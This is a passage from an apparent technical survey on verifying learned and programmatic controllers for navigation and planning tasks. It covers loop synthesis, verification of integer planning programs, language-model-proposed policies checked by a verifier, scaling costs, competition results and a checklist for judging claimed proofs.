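In *Program Machine Policy*, Lin, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out that the modes of Inala and colleagues can hold only very simple rules and that the teacher needs an accurate model. In the state machines in this paper, each mode is a short program for an agent on a grid, with loops and conditions, and a learned function chooses the next mode. These controllers also worked on longer tasks than those they were trained on, though the evidence again comes from tests.

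### Programs with loops for a given layout

Shabadi, Fijalkow and Matricon (2024, *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*) prove how long a program with loops has to be. Their "gridworld" is a square floor with continuous positions, divided into convex regions. In each region the agent may move only in certain directions, such as right and down, or in any combination of them. There is no noise, and the agent must reach a target region in as few moves as possible.

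In one example, four regions surround the target and the agent spirals inward through them. The program needs only one loop of four instructions, one for each boundary between neighbouring regions, instead of a separate line for every crossing. Each instruction gives the stretch of boundary to aim for next and which end of it to prefer. The loop stops when the agent reaches an edge of the target.

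A single loop isn't always enough. In another example, the shortest route crosses the same triangular region twice, first to the right and later to the left, so a rule that assigns one direction to each region fails. Programs in this language are therefore sequences of loops, and the agent can tell how far it has got from which loop is running.

The synthesis algorithm works backwards:

1. Starting from the edges of the target, it finds all stretches of boundary from which one move reaches the target, then all stretches from which one move reaches those, and so on, leaving out stretches it has already covered.
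2. Once it has covered the starting position, it reads off the shortest route.
3. It follows this route and starts a new loop whenever the route crosses an edge for the first time. When the route repeats an earlier crossing, it merges the two instructions into one.

Shabadi and colleagues prove that the resulting program is optimal and that its length grows at most with the fourth power of the number of regions. R regions have at most R² edges, so the program has at most R² loops. The m-th loop has at most 12m instructions, which gives a total of at most roughly 6R⁴. For the five regions of the spiral, the exact sum gives a limit of 3,900 instructions, but the program needs only four. The bound counts each coordinate as one unit of storage, although exact coordinates can take more space as the route gets longer.

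The theorem covers every layout of this type in which the agent can reach the target, but each program is correct only for the layout it was built for. If one wall moves, the algorithm has to run again. Shabadi and colleagues leave to future work how to verify a program that someone else has written and how well programs carry over to other layouts.

### Proving a loop for every starting number

A single program can work for any number of rooms if it takes that number as input. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2025) verify such programs automatically in *Automatic Verification of Linear Integer Planning Programs via Forgetting in LIAUPF*. Each state consists of whole numbers and true-or-false facts, so there can be infinitely many starting states.

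Take an agent that has to press a button in the last room of a corridor and return. Let n be the number of rooms ahead of it and m the number behind it. Moving forward requires n > 0, lowers n by 1 and raises m by 1. Moving back does the opposite and requires m > 0. Pressing the button requires n = 0. The program is:

while n ≠ 0 do forward; press; while m ≠ 0 do back

The verifier replaces each loop with its overall effect. If n starts at 0 or more, the first loop runs n times, leaving n at 0 and adding n's starting value to m. The agent can therefore press the button, and the second loop runs m times, leaving m at 0. With the loops replaced, the question involves only addition and comparison of whole numbers, so a standard solver can always decide it. The answer holds for every n from 0 upwards.

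If the programmer had written n ≠ 1 in the first loop, the agent would stop one room short and be unable to press the button. In a corridor with no rooms ahead, n would start below 1, so the loop condition would never become false. The verifier would reject the program. It checks whether the program ends and every action is possible when its turn comes, and whether the goal holds at the end.

This works only for programs with no "if" statements, no nested loops, and no actions whose effects depend on conditions. Each loop must also compare a linear expression with zero, and the expression must change by exactly 1 on every pass. Without restrictions, the problem is undecidable.

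Fang and colleagues tested the verifier on 47 planning problems. An existing tool wrote the programs from two to five example solutions, each for a different starting state. For 31 problems, at least one program fell within the restricted class, and checking each such program took less than a second. Some programs learned from only a few examples failed the check, which shows why a proof is needed. On the Grid problem, the program learned from two examples failed, while those learned from three or more passed. Hall-A needed five examples. With five, 29 of the 31 problems had a correct program. The method couldn't verify the program for visiting every cell of a grid, because it had nested loops.

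The guarantee covers all sizes, but it assumes that "forward" always takes the agent to the next room. The proof of a single leg can justify this assumption for a continuous corridor. Together, the two proofs would cover the round trip for any number of identical rooms.

### Learning how the controller changes with the task

In all these examples, one controller handles every size. Subramanian, Kushwah and colleagues, in *Inductive Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Specifications* (2025), instead learn how to turn the controller for one task into the controller for the next. Their tasks come in numbered families. In one family, a robot arm moves a tower of eight blocks to another place, and task i is to move the i-th block.

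For each leg, their method trains a network for task 0. It then learns two numbers, a and b, for every weight w in the network, such that

w(i + 1) = a · w(i) + b

gives the weights for the next task. Applying the formula repeatedly produces a network for any task number without further training. The method can also learn where a family changes character. In one family the start shifts to the right from task to task, and the best route goes through one intermediate region up to task 4 and through another from task 5 on. The method learned this rule from examples.

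After training on six tasks in the simplest family, a single trip across an open floor, the method succeeded on up to 99 new ones. It succeeded on 22 with an obstacle and on five when each trip had five stops. A task counted as a success if more than 90% of 1,000 runs met the specification. That is a low standard for a chain of tasks, since a controller with a 90% chance of moving each block correctly would move all eight blocks in a chain correctly only 43% of the time.

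These results cover only the tasks tested, and the formula makes it risky to assume that the pattern continues. If a is 1.01 and b is 0, a weight is 2.7 times its original value at task 100 and about 21,000 times at task 1,000. An ordinary induction over rooms wouldn't help, because every task has a different network. The proof would have to cover the whole sequence of networks at once.

### Policies that a language model proposes and a verifier checks

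In *Prompt, Prove, Patch* (2026), Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues have a language model write the policy as a set of rules. The rules use features that mean the same thing in a task of any size, such as "the number of undelivered packages". A symbolic verifier then checks the policy on a set of small training tasks.

The rules may allow several actions in the same state, so the verifier follows every action that they allow. It accepts the policy if all these runs reach the goal. Otherwise it returns one of two counterexamples:

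- an open state, where the goal is not yet reached and no rule allows any action,
- a cycle, on which the agent could go round forever.

The model uses the counterexample to revise its rules or add features, and the verifier checks again. Once the policy passes, a program runs it on larger validation tasks, following only one allowed action at each step. The process took fewer than 30 rounds on most of the 15 planning domains, but took 329 on one.

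The proof covers only the training tasks, usually about 100 per domain. Drexler and colleagues tested the policies on much larger tasks by running them. The policies solved all the generated test tasks in 14 domains, but not in Driverlog, where drivers, trucks and packages all have to reach set places. The Driverlog policy passed the proof on all 100 training tasks and solved all 100 validation tasks, but only 60 of the 100 test tasks. The features could measure the shortest distance from any driver to any driver's destination, but not the distance from each driver to their own. The shortest distance was therefore zero even when a driver was standing at someone else's destination.

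Drexler and colleagues leave proofs for whole families of tasks to future work. For one of their simpler policies, such a proof is short enough to do by hand. In the Delivery domain, a truck on a grid takes packages to their destinations, and the policy has four rules:

| Situation | What the next step must do |
|---|---|
| A package on the truck is at its destination | Unload it |
| The truck is carrying packages, but none is at its destination | Get closer to the destination of one of them |
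| The truck is empty and an undelivered package is here | Load it |
| The truck is empty and no undelivered package is here | Get closer to an undelivered package |

The proof uses three quantities, in order of importance: the number of undelivered packages, whether the truck is empty (1 if it is, 0 if not), and the distance to the next stop. Unloading lowers the first. Loading lowers the second and leaves the first unchanged. Getting closer lowers the third and leaves the other two unchanged. Every step therefore lowers one quantity without raising a more important one. This can't go on forever, so there are no cycles. If the grid is connected, one of the rules always allows a step while any package is undelivered, so there are no open states either. The four rules work for one truck on a connected grid of any size with any number of packages, whereas the automatic proof covered only grid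 sizes from 2 to 5 and at most four packages.

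## Measuring how far the methods scale

The computation a proof needs depends on the number of rooms, distinct legs and state variables, the steps per leg, the size of the network, the noise, the moving obstacles and the specification. Each affects some methods much more than others. Once the proof shows that a lap starting anywhere in a set of states ends inside that set, further laps need no extra computation.

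### Why extra laps are free

Once the last set computed for a lap lies inside the first, the sets already computed cover every later lap. Without this containment, verifying 1,000 laps of four 20-step legs would require computing 80,000 sets, with errors accumulating throughout, and the proof would not cover any further laps. On a finite grid, the checker likewise examines each product state once, however often the agent returns to it.

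When the probability bound is below one, keeping the same guarantee over more laps requires a steeper certificate and a finer mesh.

### What makes a proof expensive

The amount of work usually depends more on the number of distinct legs than on the number of rooms. A floor of k × k rooms with a door between all neighbours has 4k(k − 1) legs between adjacent rooms, counting both directions. That is 24 legs for nine rooms and 360 for a hundred, but a lap through four adjacent rooms uses only four legs on either floor. VEL-∞ builds its graph from the specification, so rooms that the task doesn't name add no legs. CLAPS, the supermartingale method of Žikelić and colleagues, used a graph with all nine rooms. For each leg, it also runs a binary search for the highest probability it can prove, repeating training and verification in every round. Narrowing the answer to one percentage point takes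 about seven rounds.

Methods that follow the agent over time do worse on long legs. In reachability analysis the error grows, and the exact encoding in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* needs more variables. A supermartingale avoids both problems because its conditions concern single steps. However, if the agent approaches the target slowly, the supermartingale decreases less at each step, and checking a smaller decrease requires a finer mesh.

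Meshes scale worst with the number of state variables. At the spacing that gave 2.25 million points for the floor of 9Rooms, six variables with the same range would need about 10^19 points. Taylor models grow more slowly. A model of degree 4 has at most 15 terms with two variables and at most 210 with six. The number of face directions in the polyhedra of Bacci and colleagues also grows slowly, since an octagon-style shape in n variables has 2n² of them, or 72 for six variables. But the program solves one optimisation problem for every combination of direction, action and polyhedron, and each polyhedron can lead to a new one for each action. With two actions, one polyhedron could become 1,024 in ten steps.

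Network size affects any verifier that analyses the network's internals. The exact encoding uses one integer variable per ReLU neuron, so two layers of 64 neurons need 128 variables. On a grid, a larger network only slows each of the model checker's queries, and distillation removes the network from the proof entirely.

Noise widens reachable sets, and with enough noise the smallest entry set that closes no longer fits inside the target. On a grid, noise adds transitions, since a move with two possible slips has three outcomes instead of one. A supermartingale verifier must bound an expected value at every mesh point. If it splits the range of each noise variable into ten intervals, two noise variables give 100 combinations and six give a million.

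A moving obstacle makes verification harder on a continuous floor as well as on a grid. It adds at least two state variables, which would increase the 9Rooms mesh from 2.25 million points to about five trillion. It also makes it harder to show that a lap ends inside the entry set it started from. The obstacle's position is part of the state, so that set has to include every place the obstacle may be when the agent returns.

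The specification of a fixed lap grows linearly with the number of rooms, because each extra room adds one vertex and one edge to the graph of legs. Specifications of tasks without a fixed order can grow much faster. A deterministic automaton that monitors whether an agent has visited ten rooms in any order needs 1,024 states, one for each set of rooms already visited. In Wang and Zhu's language, the user would have to join more than 3.6 million orders with "or". Marzari and colleagues warn in their survey that the product of environment and automaton can be exponentially larger than the original system.

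### The drone study

Wang and Zhu measured how VEL-∞ scales with the number of legs in a cycle, using their two-dimensional drone with six state variables. The drone starts at a point A, flies counterclockwise from one point to the next, and returns to A on the last leg. With four legs, the specification is "repeat (achieve A; achieve B; achieve C; achieve D)". They tested cycles of three to six legs, and the number of simulated steps needed for training grew linearly with the number of legs.

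A method that trains a separate controller for each leg should show linear growth if the legs are about equally hard. Growth could still have been faster than linear, because VEL-∞ narrows the region at each hand-over, which might have made later legs harder to train. This doesn't seem to have happened for up to six legs. The study used the same drone throughout, so it provides no evidence about growth with the number of state variables.

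It also measures training, not verification. The conference paper gives no verification times, though its extended version or code, both in the same public repository, might. Verification could take a long time because distillation runs the verifier many times. If a verifier run takes two seconds, each update takes 40 seconds, so a leg that needs 100 updates would require over an hour of verification and a six-leg cycle almost seven hours. Verification time should also grow linearly with the number of similar legs, but the training curves don't show how fast.

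### Where verification tools stand in 2026

The best common measure of scale is a yearly competition for tools that verify neural networks in a closed loop. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the results of the eighth round, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. Each benchmark task ends after a fixed time of at most 40 seconds, and none requires the controller to complete a lap.

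One benchmark closely resembles moving from one room to the next. A robot with four state variables (two for position, plus heading and speed) starts in a square 0.2 units wide. It has to avoid an obstacle and be inside a goal region one unit wide after six seconds, or 30 control steps. There is no noise. The organisers supplied two networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. They trained one in the ordinary way and the other on small sets of states instead of single states, so that it learned to behave well on the whole set.

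| Tool | Ordinary network | Network trained on sets |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | Proved in 412 s | Proved in 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | Proved in 135 s, 640 pieces | Proved in 22 s, 25 pieces |
| JuliaReach | No proof | Proved in 7.6 s |
| immrax | No result listed | Proved in 33 s, 225 pieces |

The pieces are the parts a tool split the starting set into. Training on sets made verification about 180 times faster with CORA and six times faster with CROWN-Reach, although the networks have the same number of neurons. Network size alone is therefore a poor predictor of how long verification takes.

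Even this proof wouldn't cover another leg, because it assumes that the robot starts with a heading and speed of exactly zero. The robot may finish the first leg with different values, anywhere in a goal region with 25 times the area of the starting square.

The harder benchmarks show how the cost drivers work in practice:

- A drone with 12 state variables has to climb to a set height within five seconds. CORA proved this in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach managed a proof only from a starting set one hundredth as wide in each of the six variables that vary.
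- The cart-pole task has only four state variables but runs for 500 control steps. Only CORA produced a proof, and it had to shrink the starting set to 40% of its width in each variable, which leaves less than 3% of the volume.
- In the spacecraft docking task, the speed limit depends on the distance to the other craft. No tool proved it from the full starting set. Sasaki and colleagues blame the nonlinear specification, since the motion itself is fairly simple.

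The networks in the competition have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Between 2025 and 2026, the list of solved benchmarks hardly changed. The main progress was in speed. JuliaReach, for example, cut one proof from 40 minutes to 14. Manganaris and colleagues describe a move towards general-purpose foundation models for robots, which are far larger than any network in the competition.

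Most tools for learned controllers still check one decision at a time. In the taxonomy of Marzari and colleagues, only three entries cover more than one step. This count is slightly low, because the taxonomy lists NNV as a single-step tool even though it has competed in earlier rounds of the closed-loop competition.

### The largest cases so far

The table gives the largest relevant case for each main method. The times come from different computers, and some include training, so they only show orders of magnitude.

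| Method | Case | State | Controller | Guarantee | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | 10 × 10 grid with two moving obstacles (11 × 11 also worked) | About 1 million states | Neural network | Exact probability | 56 min |
| Carr and colleagues | Endless trips between two cells of a 20 × 20 grid | 11,980 states | Finite-state, from a recurrent network | 99% forever | 55 min |
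| Wang and Zhu | Endless cycle of six legs | 6 variables | Time-varying linear | Every run, forever | Not in the conference paper |
| Bacci and colleagues | Cruise control, no rooms | 6 variables | Network, 2 layers of 64 | Safety forever | 171 s on average |
| *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* | Cart-pole, no rooms | 4 variables | Recurrent network, 32 units | Safety forever | 41 s |
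| CORA, in Sasaki and colleagues | Drone climb, no rooms | 12 variables | Network, 3 layers of 64 | Every run, for 5 s | 33 s |
| Žikelić and colleagues | Three-leg trip through nine rooms | 2 variables | Neural networks | At least 33%, one trip | Limit of 4 h per leg |
| Henzinger and colleagues | Random walks, no rooms | 1 variable | No neural network | At least 99.99%, forever | Up to about 3 min |
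| Neary and colleagues | Five-leg trip through a labyrinth | 1,600 states | Neural networks | Estimated 95%, one trip | Under 2 million training steps |

Only Wang and Zhu combine several legs, continuous positions and a guarantee that holds forever on every run, but the table lists no time for their work. Results for larger buildings, such as the 49-room grid of Delgrange and colleagues, come only with weaker guarantees.

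### A fair test

Published results don't allow a direct comparison of these methods, even when they use the same rooms. For example, on the leg from room (3,2) to room (3,3), Žikelić and colleagues proved a 74.5% bound, while Wang and Zhu proved certain success. The two papers verified different controllers and print different noise formulas, so the difference can't be attributed to either verification method.

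A fair test would start from one file that fixes the walls, the rule of motion, the noise and the timing of the controller. Timing can change the result. In the competition's single-pendulum task, three tools proved that a controller works when it updates its action every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, assumed continuous updates and found a failing run. The competition currently describes its specifications in plain text, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that a standard format would help.

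The methods must also be compared on the same entry sets. A proof that covers only 3% of the starting volume is a real result, but it shouldn't count as solving the original task. For a lap, however, each method should be free to choose its own hand-over sets within the same target regions, because finding sets that close the loop is part of the problem.

The measured time should run until the method gives a verdict and should include failed attempts. Bacci and colleagues proved five of 22 cruise controllers safe under sensor error, in 124 seconds on average. If each of the other 17 attempts used its full 300 seconds, the total comes to 1,144 seconds per proof, about nine times the average for successful proofs. The total should also include time spent choosing settings. The CORA team tuned its settings for every benchmark, but the published times cover only the final runs. The number of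 processor cores also matters, because CROWN-Reach checks its pieces in parallel, while JuliaReach checked 240 pieces of one task in sequence.

The test should report the share of attempted legs that were proved, as well as the time. Žikelić and colleagues show their failed legs as grey lines in a drawing, but a count, with the reason for each failure, would let readers compare methods.

The tester can measure tightness by dividing the width of the computed set at each hand-over by the width that simulated runs reach. The simulation should search for the most harmful noise instead of drawing it at random. In the single-leg example, the ratio would be about 1.7 for a verifier that starts a fresh Taylor model every two steps. For probability bounds, the tester can compare the proved failure rate with the simulated one.

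The last part of the test adds rooms in two series. In the first, the floor grows from nine rooms to 16, 25 and 100 while the lap stays at four legs. Computing time should barely increase for a method that verifies one leg at a time. In the second, the lap grows to include both identical and different legs, which would show whether a method can reuse a proof. Further series could add obstacles or state variables one at a time.

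Comparisons with ordinary learning methods should measure more than reward. Wang and Zhu conclude that VEL-∞ adheres to formal specifications better and learns more efficiently than existing learning methods, but they report no attempt to verify the other methods' controllers. Distilling those controllers and running the same verifier on them would show how much of the advantage comes from training with the verifier. The test should also report collisions separately, because a low visit count can mean that the agent crashed or that it got lost.

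### Checklist for a claimed proof

A reader who wants to judge a claim should ask the authors for the following:

1. The model file, with the rule of motion, the walls, the noise limit and the length of a time step. If the model has only whole time steps, the file should also give the margin added to the walls.
2. The specification in the form that the verifier read, with at least one simulated run that satisfies it, to rule out a proof that holds only because no run exists.
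3. The file of the controller that the verifier checked, and confirmation that the robot runs this same file and not the network it came from.
4. The entry set and final computed set of every leg, and the smallest margin by which a final set fits inside the next entry set. For an endless task, the margin at the end of the lap is the one to look at first.
5. The exact strength of the guarantee: every run, probability one, or a stated probability. A probability below one needs a number of laps beside it, and an estimate from samples needs a confidence level and the number of runs.
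6. A log of all attempts, including timeouts and changes of settings, with the total time, the memory used and the hardware.
7. A bound on the difference between the model and the real system, with the data behind it.
8. The verifier's version, settings and method of rounding, and a script that checks again that each computed set leads into the next.
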